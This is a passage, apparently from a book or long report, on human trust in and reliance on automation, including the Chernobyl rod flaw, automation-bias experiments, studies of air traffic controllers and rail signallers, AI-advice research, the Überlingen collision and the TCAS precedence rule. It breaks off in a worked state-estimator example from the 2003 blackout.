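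Operators could even have brought the reactor into a dangerous state without breaking any rules. In the commission's example, a reactor is running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 when an automatic system reduces its power to 200–300 MW because of a fault elsewhere in the plant. Within about an hour, xenon could bring the margin below 15. The rules would then have required the operator to shut the reactor down, which could have led to a similar accident.

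Soviet officials told INSAG that after the accident they had given RBMK control rooms a numerical display of the margin. They had also added fixed absorbers, redesigned the rods to eliminate the column of water, and installed 24 fast-acting safety rods, so that less depended on how operators responded to the margin. Operators also lost some discretion, because bypassing the emergency protection now required two keys and was no longer allowed while the reactor was at power.

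### Secrecy and operator error

In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. INSAG found this plausible and based INSAG-1 largely on their account. INSAG-7 withdrew or changed several of the charges:

| What the operators did | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 MW | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
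| Disabled the emergency core cooling | Violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had; no effect on the accident |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown for when both turbines stop | It would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Let the margin fall too low | Violation | Violation, and more dangerous than INSAG-1 had indicated |

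The Soviet commission held that disabling the core cooling did break the operating procedures, but it agreed that this had no effect on the accident.

INSAG still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", and it criticised them most severely for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. This criticism is fair even if they knew nothing about the rods, because they knew that the reactor was not in the condition the test plan called for and they could have stopped the test. The missing information explains why someone would have pressed the shutdown button without fear better than it explains the decision to change the test.

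Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer at the plant that night, blamed the accident entirely on the design in *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991). A reply to INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International criticizes both the designers and the IAEA's experts for putting too much weight on the margin. INSAG was not certain what had started the surge. It thought the rods were probably decisive, but noted that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have caused almost the same accident in a reactor like this.

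It is harder to say how much of this was due to secrecy. The general danger of steam in such a reactor was no secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* quotes a 1975 introductory American textbook that describes how boiling can increase power and so cause more boiling. The designers had also told the plants about the rods in 1984. But because the Leningrad accident had been falsely explained, an engineer at Chernobyl who looked into it would have found the wrong cause. This centralised control of information did more harm than silence would have done, because a false explanation gives people less reason to keep asking.

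A warning can also get lost without state secrecy. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Little harm resulted because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same events at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The company and the NRC both investigated, but the President's Commission on Three Mile Island found that neither had told other utilities what their operators should do in such a case.

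The comparison suggests that Chernobyl's operators might have remained uninformed even in a more open system. In both countries, engineers recognised a danger and wrote it down, but nobody made sure that operators received a clear instruction and the reason for it. Secrecy seems to have mattered more after the accidents. Within seven months of the accident at Three Mile Island, the President's Commission had published what went wrong at Davis-Besse. In Vienna, the Soviet experts did not mention the flaw in the rods. Some foreign analysts then could not reproduce the published power surge without an additional cause, and began to suspect the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

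## From 1988: experiments on when people follow automation

Staff at Chernobyl logged the margin program as unreliable because it left out 12 rods. Many operators know too little about their software to judge it that precisely. From the 1980s, researchers studied what else people base their judgments on, first in factories and then in simulators.

### Mill workers and the ironies of automation

In 1988 Shoshana Zuboff published field studies of operators adapting to computerised manufacturing, including the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. According to Lee and See's summary, groups of operators who had already worked with computers trusted and accepted the new systems more. Trust began with trial and error, grew as operators learned how the technology worked, and ended in a leap of faith.

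Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already explained why operators struggle to supervise automated decisions. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, then ask a person to supervise it. That person cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if engineers installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle a disagreement. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

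Operators also lose the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner, and will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

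People also cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour without their attention slipping if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too big to control.

Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. She recommended that if operators must check decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

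Bainbridge drew on existing studies and examples from industry, and did not measure how common these problems were. She describes a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. She discusses this as a matter of skill and status rather than distrust. Operators who wanted to stay in practice might have switched to manual control even if they trusted the computer completely.

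### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and introduced faults of different sizes. Participants could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust as they went. Trust rose as participants gained experience, fell when a fault occurred and then recovered. Lee and Moray described this pattern with a "trust transfer function", an equation for how trust responds to events over time.

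Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a plant of this type. In the first, both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several runs, so participants could still distrust a controller after the fault had gone. The second experiment added participants' confidence in their own manual control. The resulting model, slightly simplified, is:

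use of automation = carry-over from earlier use + weight × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias

Suppose a participant rates their trust in an automatic pump controller at 6 out of 10 and their own ability to run the pump at 8. The model predicts that they will lean towards manual control. Then trouble elsewhere in the plant keeps them so busy that their self-confidence drops to 4. They now lean towards the automatic controller, although it works no better than before. People in such experiments sometimes turned to unreliable automation during faults because they could not cope with manual control.

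The model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much participants used the three automatic controllers. These figures reflect not only trust but also self-confidence and each person's bias towards or against automation. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and participants' biases matched their general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, participants more often checked the automation they distrusted.

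Combined with Bainbridge's point about fading skills, the model implies that operators who rarely control a plant by hand would become less confident in their own ability, and so rely more on the automation even if it has not improved.

In a related pasteurisation experiment, any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This may be sensible if small errors can signal larger ones to come, but it means designers cannot assume that people will overlook harmless mistakes.

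### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse means relying on it too little. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without considering the effect on people's performance and leave operators with whatever tasks remain, as happened to the operators Bainbridge described.

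Misuse and disuse are easier to tell apart after the event than during a shift. An operator who rejects a recommendation may not learn for hours whether it was right, and sometimes never does. If an operator cuts load to prevent a cascade, for example, no one can observe whether the cascade would have happened otherwise.

Lee and See looked for what trust should rest on if it is to prevent both errors, and grouped the evidence under three headings:

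- Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

Problems with performance, process and purpose can occur separately. The American reactor displays that constantly signalled a leak failed on performance, and anyone could see it. The doubt in the Chernobyl log was about the program's process. Staff at Chernobyl also misunderstood the purpose of the margin.

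Lee and See argue that trust based on only one of these is fragile. An operator who knows only that a tool has been right so far cannot tell whether one error is a fluke or the start of a series, while someone who understands its process often can. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, so that a dispatcher might trust a program's flow calculations on an ordinary day and doubt its voltage calculations during a storm.

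### Why most alarms can be false

Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the fault is. A monitor might detect 99 per cent of faults and give a false alarm in only 1 per cent of checks on healthy equipment. If a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, then 100,000 checks will include 100 faults, and the monitor will detect 99 of them. It will also raise 999 false alarms, which is 1 per cent of the 99,900 checks on healthy equipment.

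share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 9%

An operator who dismisses every alarm will therefore be correct about ten times in eleven, but will miss 99 real faults. Pipeline controllers later faced a similar problem with leak alarms.

Better detection would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real, which would still be about 9 per cent if the monitor caught all 100 faults. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about 50 per cent. Alternatively, if a second monitor with the same error rates as the first had to confirm each alarm, about 91 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real, provided the two monitors' errors were independent. Two programs that read the same faulty sensor do not make independent errors.

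The monitor's silence is far more informative than its alarms. It stays silent in 98,902 checks and misses a fault in only one of them. An operator therefore has good reason to stop looking for faults when there is no alarm, but this habit becomes dangerous if the monitor breaks down or encounters a fault its designers did not anticipate.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that people were better off without an aid when its reliability was below about 70 per cent. People may not notice when an aid is this unreliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* gives a threshold of around 75 per cent, below which people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore.

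Neither threshold is a good rule for control rooms. The monitor in the example gives the right answer in 99 per cent of checks, well above both thresholds, yet 91 per cent of its alarms are false. Experimenters have to make faults frequent enough to occur within a session, which makes a much larger share of alarms real. For rare faults, an owner needs to know what share of alarms is real and what the consequences of a missed fault would be.

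### Missed events and false instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested students in a simulated flight task for both forms of automation bias: missing events and following wrong advice. Some students had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable. When it failed to report an event, students with the computer responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and the students knew those instruments were always right.

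Professional experience did not fully protect people from relying too much on automation. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulated automated cockpit. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures that triggered no alert. When a false message reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down, although other indicators showed that it was running normally. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference.

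Lee and See cite an experiment that gives employers little reason to screen out trusting people. It measured participants' general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants with high scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

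### Air traffic controllers and their own solutions

If operators cannot fully check a recommendation, they may judge it by whether they would have done the same. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested this in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* with 16 air traffic controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. The controllers had 2.5 years' experience on average, and three were still trainees. Westin (2017) describes the experiment in detail in *Strategic Conformance*.

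In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft by hand in two-minute scenarios, and the researchers recorded their solutions. In the fourth week, the controllers met the same conflicts again, but the researchers had disguised them by rotating the maps and renaming the exit points. This time the screen recommended a solution, supposedly from an automated system. Half the recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solution. The others came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently. No controller reported recognising their own work.

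| Condition | Recommendations accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

The top two rows cover the same 512 recommendations as the bottom two. Every recommendation would have resolved the conflict, so the controllers rejected many workable solutions. Since the advice from both sources was safe, the 18-percentage-point gap between them reflects how well the advice matched the controller's own approach.

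The effect of traffic was just as large. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure accepted advice before they had fully evaluated it. All the advice in the experiment worked, so this did no harm, but it also means the experiment cannot show whether controllers would accept more bad advice if it resembled their own solutions. That seems a real danger, and Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

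The experiment also compared runs in which a recommendation took effect only if the controller approved it with runs in which it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. The researchers found no difference between the two. Controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so the 15 seconds seldom ran out. The result could have been different with a three-second countdown or several conflicts at once.

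Surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. They may have been biased against automation or against advice from anyone, or they may have changed their minds. Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated these explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

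The five experienced controllers received some recommendations supposedly from a human controller and others supposedly from automation. In questionnaires they preferred the human source, but this preference made little difference to which recommendations they accepted. The result is weak evidence either way because there were so few participants and part of one person's data was lost.

The controllers' inconsistency is a better candidate explanation. The 14 controllers each solved the same conflict four times by hand. Ten were consistent across all four attempts by at least one of the researchers' criteria, but only three always chose the same aircraft and turned it to the right. Westin's later analysis found that controllers were consistent in broad strategy, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but inconsistent in details such as the direction of a turn.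 A tool that copied a controller's last solution exactly might therefore copy details that the controller did not care about or would now choose differently.

The nine trainees also tried a display that showed more of the aircraft's possible speeds and gave better clues to where the conflicting traffic was. They thought it made the recommendations easier to understand. Matching a controller's own solution had only a small benefit in this follow-up, so the 18-point gap from Shannon may not hold elsewhere.

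### Rail signallers who intervene

British rail signallers offer evidence from real work. For decades, software called Automatic Route Setting has run on parts of the network, setting train routes according to the timetable and deciding which late train goes first. A signaller can switch it off, block it from one stretch of track, or set a route before the software does. The software does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

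Researchers observed 21 signallers in four signalling centres, all of whom had used the software for at least five years. They recorded the signallers' activity every five seconds during 24 sessions of 90 minutes each. On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring and 9 per cent intervening. Intervention ranged from 1 to 19 per cent of the time, and differed a great deal even between people who handled nearly identical traffic at the same workstation. Only one signaller chose not to use the software.

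All the signallers agreed that the software performed well in normal conditions, but they strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. This looks like calibrated trust, or at least trust specific to the situation. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they trusted the software, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly between those who intervened a lot and those who intervened little.

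The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical systems than reliability or competence. The evidence for this is thin. They compared 19 signallers' answers to 19 questionnaire items across three kinds of behaviour, making 57 comparisons. About three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. Nine passed, seven of them for intervention, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But the signallers all worked with the same mature system and largely agreed about its abilities, so competence could hardly explain differences between them, even if it was the main reason they used the software.

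The study also counted interventions as disuse, but a signaller who steps in to prevent a delay the software would have caused is using the software well. Nobody measured whether the trains ran better or worse after each intervention, so the signallers who intervened most may have trusted the software too little or may have been the most skilful.

The signallers sustained their monitoring better than Bainbridge's half-hour limit might suggest. They alternated between watching closely and sitting back, and the longest period at the desk without any signalling activity was 4 minutes 35 seconds. Unlike participants in classic vigilance experiments, they had trains to follow and decisions to anticipate. However, an observer can record that someone is facing the screens but not how much they are taking in.

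### Reliance on AI advice

Research on AI advice has also had difficulty separating trust from good use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. Neither measures of trust nor the share of advice that people accept captures this.

Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One operator accepts them all without checking and makes 90 correct decisions. A second checks them, and accepts 81 of the 90 good recommendations and 2 of the 10 bad ones. If this operator always decides correctly after rejecting bad advice and wrongly after rejecting good advice, they make 81 + 8 = 89 correct decisions, one fewer than the first. Whether the checking was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting bad advice could black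 out a city and rejecting good advice only wastes some fuel, it is much better to have the second operator on shift.

This helps to explain why people working with AI often do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that the average loss was 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. The combination tended to beat both where people alone outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

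People with AI still did better than people without it, a result that the average does not show and that matters more to many utilities. A utility that must by law keep an operator in charge cannot choose the AI alone, so the sensible comparison is between operators with the tool and operators without it. Still, the experiments suggest that utilities should not assume human approval improves accuracy.

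Explanations have had mixed results so far as a remedy, although Lee and See and the rail study both suggest that understanding matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve combined performance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Attempts to improve it with explanations and other interventions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Westin and colleagues note that a well-designed explanation can win acceptance while concealing the automation's errors.

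Perhaps explanations work when they give people something they can check. A signaller learns over years how the route-setting software treats late trains, and sees the result each time. A participant in an AI experiment may see a new explanation for each case and have little chance to learn when to doubt it.

### From students to licensed operators

Of the 22 studies in that review, 20 used novices. The tasks came mostly from education, business and leisure, and seven studies only simulated the AI. The experiments with pasteurisation plants and flight tasks also relied heavily on students. This work is therefore a poor basis for estimating an operator's likely error rate.

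Some effects seem to run in the same direction among trained operators. Trained pilots missed unannounced failures much as students did. Signallers who reported less trust intervened more, consistent with the pasteurisation experiments, though the rail study did not show which caused which. Training does not necessarily make people warier. Lee and See cite a comparison in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

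Operators' working conditions differ from those in experiments in ways that should change the results. Licensed operators have practised for years, know the plant, and may face an investigation if they are wrong. They also meet real faults much less often than participants in experiments do, which could make them slower to believe an alarm. Many experiments offer only a choice between manual and automatic control, whereas signallers could leave the software running and overrule it at a single junction. Tests of machine-learning tools with infrastructure operators have begun to address these differences.

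Laboratory experiments have the most trouble reproducing institutional rules about what operators may do. A participant who distrusts the pump controller can switch it off, and the model predicts that many will. Entergy's operators had little freedom to refuse when MISO ordered them to cut load.

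## 2002: the Überlingen collision and the rule on whose instruction pilots obey

Airline pilots normally have to follow air traffic controllers' instructions, much as Entergy's operators had to follow MISO's. During the 1990s, pilots also began receiving instructions from onboard collision warning systems, and the rules did not make clear which to follow if the two conflicted. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, after one crew followed the controller and the other followed the warning system, killing all 71 people on board.

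### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without ground equipment. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates the distance from the time the reply takes, and the direction from the antenna that receives it. Every second, it estimates how long the aircraft have until they are closest:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

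The Überlingen aircraft were closing at about 710 knots. TCAS issued its first kind of warning when they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, about 50 seconds from collision, and its second at 7.11 miles, with about 36 seconds left. These times are close to the high-altitude thresholds of 48 and 35 seconds given in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

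The first warning, a traffic advisory, prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. The second, a resolution advisory, gives them a manoeuvre, usually a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS never recommends a turn. Its instructions are based on the pilot starting the manoeuvre within five seconds.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". If both crews comply at 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft moves 750 feet in 30 seconds, which adds 1,500 feet of vertical separation. If one crew stays level, the separation grows by only 750 feet, and if both descend at the same rate, it does not grow at all.

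The United States made TCAS mandatory for airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, and European countries followed from 2000. Russia did not require it on domestic flights.

### The last minute at Überlingen

A Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and the Zurich control centre was responsible for both.

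One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the radar's visual conflict warning and the direct phone lines to other centres. The controller was busy with a delayed airliner on the second screen, and he told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute too late to keep the required separation.

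Controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict alarm about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the Zurich controller first. The BFU thought they were right not to broadcast, because a warning would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

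| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot starts the descent; TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says climb"; instructor: "He is guiding us down" | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
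| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb"; copilot again points it out | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

An instructor was in command of the Tupolev, and the copilot who spoke up had no assigned duties on this flight. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller also told them the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. Some of the crew had seen its lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height and course at night and at such a closing speed.

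The controller did not know that TCAS had issued advisories, because TCAS sent nothing to the ground. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew reported the descent 23 seconds after the advisory. The copilot had been away from his seat, and then the frequency was busy. The controller did not hear the report, which partly overlapped with a call from the delayed airliner on the other frequency.

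Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their TCAS instructions accurately. The controller's instruction would probably also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when the paths crossed, about 1,100 feet below the Boeing's original altitude.

### Contradictory manuals

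The Tupolev crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. But it also described correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. A table in the manual listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation.

The manufacturer's guide had a similar problem. It required pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicted with a controller's clearance, but called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. A pilot could take this to mean TCAS mattered only if the controller was absent or had failed to act.

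The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation rules, had not resolved the matter either. One of its documents warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but the warning was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Controllers were not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this rule did not apply until they received the report.

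In 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had published guidance that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions. The guidance had no legal force for either aircraft, because their home countries did not belong to the group.

The BFU named the crew's manoeuvre against the advisory as an immediate cause of the accident, and the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as a systemic one. Both findings seem fair. The prohibition in the manual was plain, but a crew with seconds to decide could not compare it with the other passages. The crew had also not trained with TCAS in a simulator, and their airline said they had never encountered a TCAS event in flight. The Boeing pilots had trained in a simulator, but their scenarios did not include an advisory that conflicted with a controller's instruction.

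### The near miss over Japan

Almost the same conflict had occurred on 31 January 2001 near Yaizu, Japan. A controller told the crew of a climbing Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS issued them a "climb" advisory and issued a "descend" advisory to the crew of an approaching DC-10. Both aircraft descended. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022), they passed an estimated 130 feet apart with a total of 677 people on board. The crews' last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people on the 747.

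The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and judged that descending would resolve the conflict. He also believed that the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. But the controller had mixed up the two flight numbers, according to press reports of the investigation summarised by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Investigators calculated that if the 747's crew had followed TCAS, the plane would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest point, well above the descending DC-10.

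In June 2001, a year before Überlingen, the Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) had already described how the pilot kept descending against the warning. But the Japanese investigators submitted their final report, which recommended following TCAS over the controller, only on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, described another case, in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend seconds before TCAS issued a "descend" advisory to the crew of an oncoming ATR 72.

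### The new rule and the reversal logic

In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories (RAs) whatever the controller had instructed. ICAO amended its provisions after the two events. According to a summary by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, pilots "shall follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. They must notify the controller immediately and return to their assigned altitude once TCAS announces that the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

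The rule makes TCAS unusual among the four grades of permission. TCAS only recommends a manoeuvre, because the pilot still flies it, but the rule leaves the pilot very little freedom to refuse.

The software also had to handle a pilot who did the opposite of what it advised. The version on both Überlingen aircraft could reverse its advisories, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Its designers had set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. At Überlingen the two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so the software did not reverse its advisories.

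Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. EUROCONTROL's simulation showed that the modification would have issued a reversal, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Version 7.1, which Europe now requires, can reverse advisories in similar encounters. The European Union's regulation on airborne collision avoidance dates from December 2011, more than nine years after the collision.

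Version 7.1 also changed an ambiguous phrase. TCAS used to announce "adjust vertical speed" to instruct a pilot to climb or descend more slowly. Learmount reported in the trade publication FlightGlobal that the pilot of a climbing Airbus A319 had responded by climbing much faster, which led to a near-collision. The announcement is now "level off", according to a booklet by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

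### How often pilots comply

Many pilots still do not follow the rule. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's going on up there?*, used radar data to assess responses to TCAS over nine million flight hours and classified only 38 per cent of resolution advisories as followed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that the aircraft moved in the opposite direction in 34 per cent of cases and notes that the results were in line with earlier studies.

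Some of these crews complied, but slowly. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. The Boeing at Überlingen also took 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, and the BFU judged that its crew had reacted correctly. But a late response leaves less room for error, and flying opposite to the advisory can cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre.

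A February 2022 edition of the study (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) again concluded that pilots often do not fly advisories correctly. It also found that some aircraft flew with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic advisories. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, puts the second group at about 50 aircraft a day.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Distrust of the system is one possible explanation, and training may be another. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practised the less common advisories, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of pilots involved in non-compliance cases reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

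It is also unclear how dangerous the non-compliance is. FlightGlobal reports that the study found cases in which the aircraft passed much closer because a pilot had not responded correctly, but too few to draw statistically significant conclusions.

### Why TCAS could take precedence

The best argument for giving TCAS precedence over the controller is coordination. A pilot whom TCAS tells to climb can infer that the other crew has probably been told to descend, but cannot know what a controller is about to tell them. If each crew uses its own judgement, two reasonable decisions can still lead to a collision, so letting pilots disregard TCAS reduces the protection of everyone in the other aircraft. This is why the BFU argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it.

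Pilots also have no time to discuss an instruction. At Überlingen the crews had 36 seconds from the first resolution advisory to the collision, and the manoeuvre needed most of that time. An operator at Entergy, by contrast, could spend several minutes on the phone with MISO about a doubtful order.

TCAS had fresher data than the controller because it updated its estimate every second. But TCAS and ground radar both rely on aircraft transponders for altitude, so a faulty report could give both TCAS and the controller the wrong altitude.

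TCAS's precedence over the controller is easier to accept because its task is narrow. It overrides the controller only on how to avoid an imminent collision, for less than a minute in a case like this, and then the controller takes over again. It does not plan routes or decide which flight goes first.

Regulators could also examine the system before they relied on it. Authorities had certified the installations on both Überlingen aircraft, and the software followed a fixed logic, so EUROCONTROL's specialists could replay it after the accident and confirm that it had issued every advisory as designed. But certification shows only that a system meets its specification, and this specification did not cover the Überlingen encounter well. Certification can also slow improvements, which may partly explain why the better reversal logic took so long to become mandatory.

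### What still overrides TCAS

Warnings of an imminent stall, wind shear or collision with the ground take priority over TCAS. The system also stops issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a descent could be more dangerous than the other aircraft.

Pilots may refuse an advisory if following it would clearly endanger their aircraft, but they may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Seeing the other aircraft is no longer a reason to refuse. Before Überlingen, German guidance and the Boeing crew's manuals allowed pilots to refuse for that reason, and the pilot near Yaizu had relied on the same kind of judgement.

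Some room for confusion remains. IATA's summary ends by telling pilots to adhere to their own airline's procedures, "which may differ from the above".

TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, or recommend a manoeuvre against one that does not report its altitude. Airliners carry only one TCAS unit, and at the time of the BFU's report an airline could keep flying an aircraft for up to ten days after the unit failed. In such cases the crew must rely on the controller and on what they can see.

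## 2003: the North American blackout and the checking of grid data

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew knew that the controller and TCAS were giving them opposite instructions. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, were slow to see that their information conflicted. For more than an hour, callers reported trouble on the grid while the operators' screens showed no new alarms, and the operators believed the screens. Shortly after 4 p.m., a blackout spread from Ohio across parts of eight states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The Department of Energy's *U.S.-Canada Task Force Presents Final Report on Blackout of August 2003* (2004) calls the blackout the worst in North American history.

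Grid operators use state estimators to catch false readings. FirstEnergy ran one every half hour, but nobody consulted the analysis based on it. The estimator at MISO, FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, was not working for most of the afternoon.

### How a state estimator finds a bad reading

A state estimator needs more readings than the minimum required to calculate the flows, so that it can compare them with each other. The usual method is weighted least squares. The software looks for the state of the grid that minimises:

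sum of weight × (reading − value in the model)²

More accurate meters get larger weights. The difference between a reading and the fitted value is called the residual.

Suppose one supply feeds two lines. The meters read 60 MW on the first line, 20 MW on the second, 40 MW at the far end of the second, and 100 MW at the supply. Ignoring losses, both ends of the second line should show the same flow, and the two lines should add up to the supply. With equal weights, the software chooses flows x and y to minimise:

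(60 − x)² + (20 − y)² + (40 − y)² + (100 − x − y)²

This is smallest when 2x + y = 160 and x + 3y = 160, which gives x = 64 and y = 32.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | First fit | Residual | Normalised residual | Fit without the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
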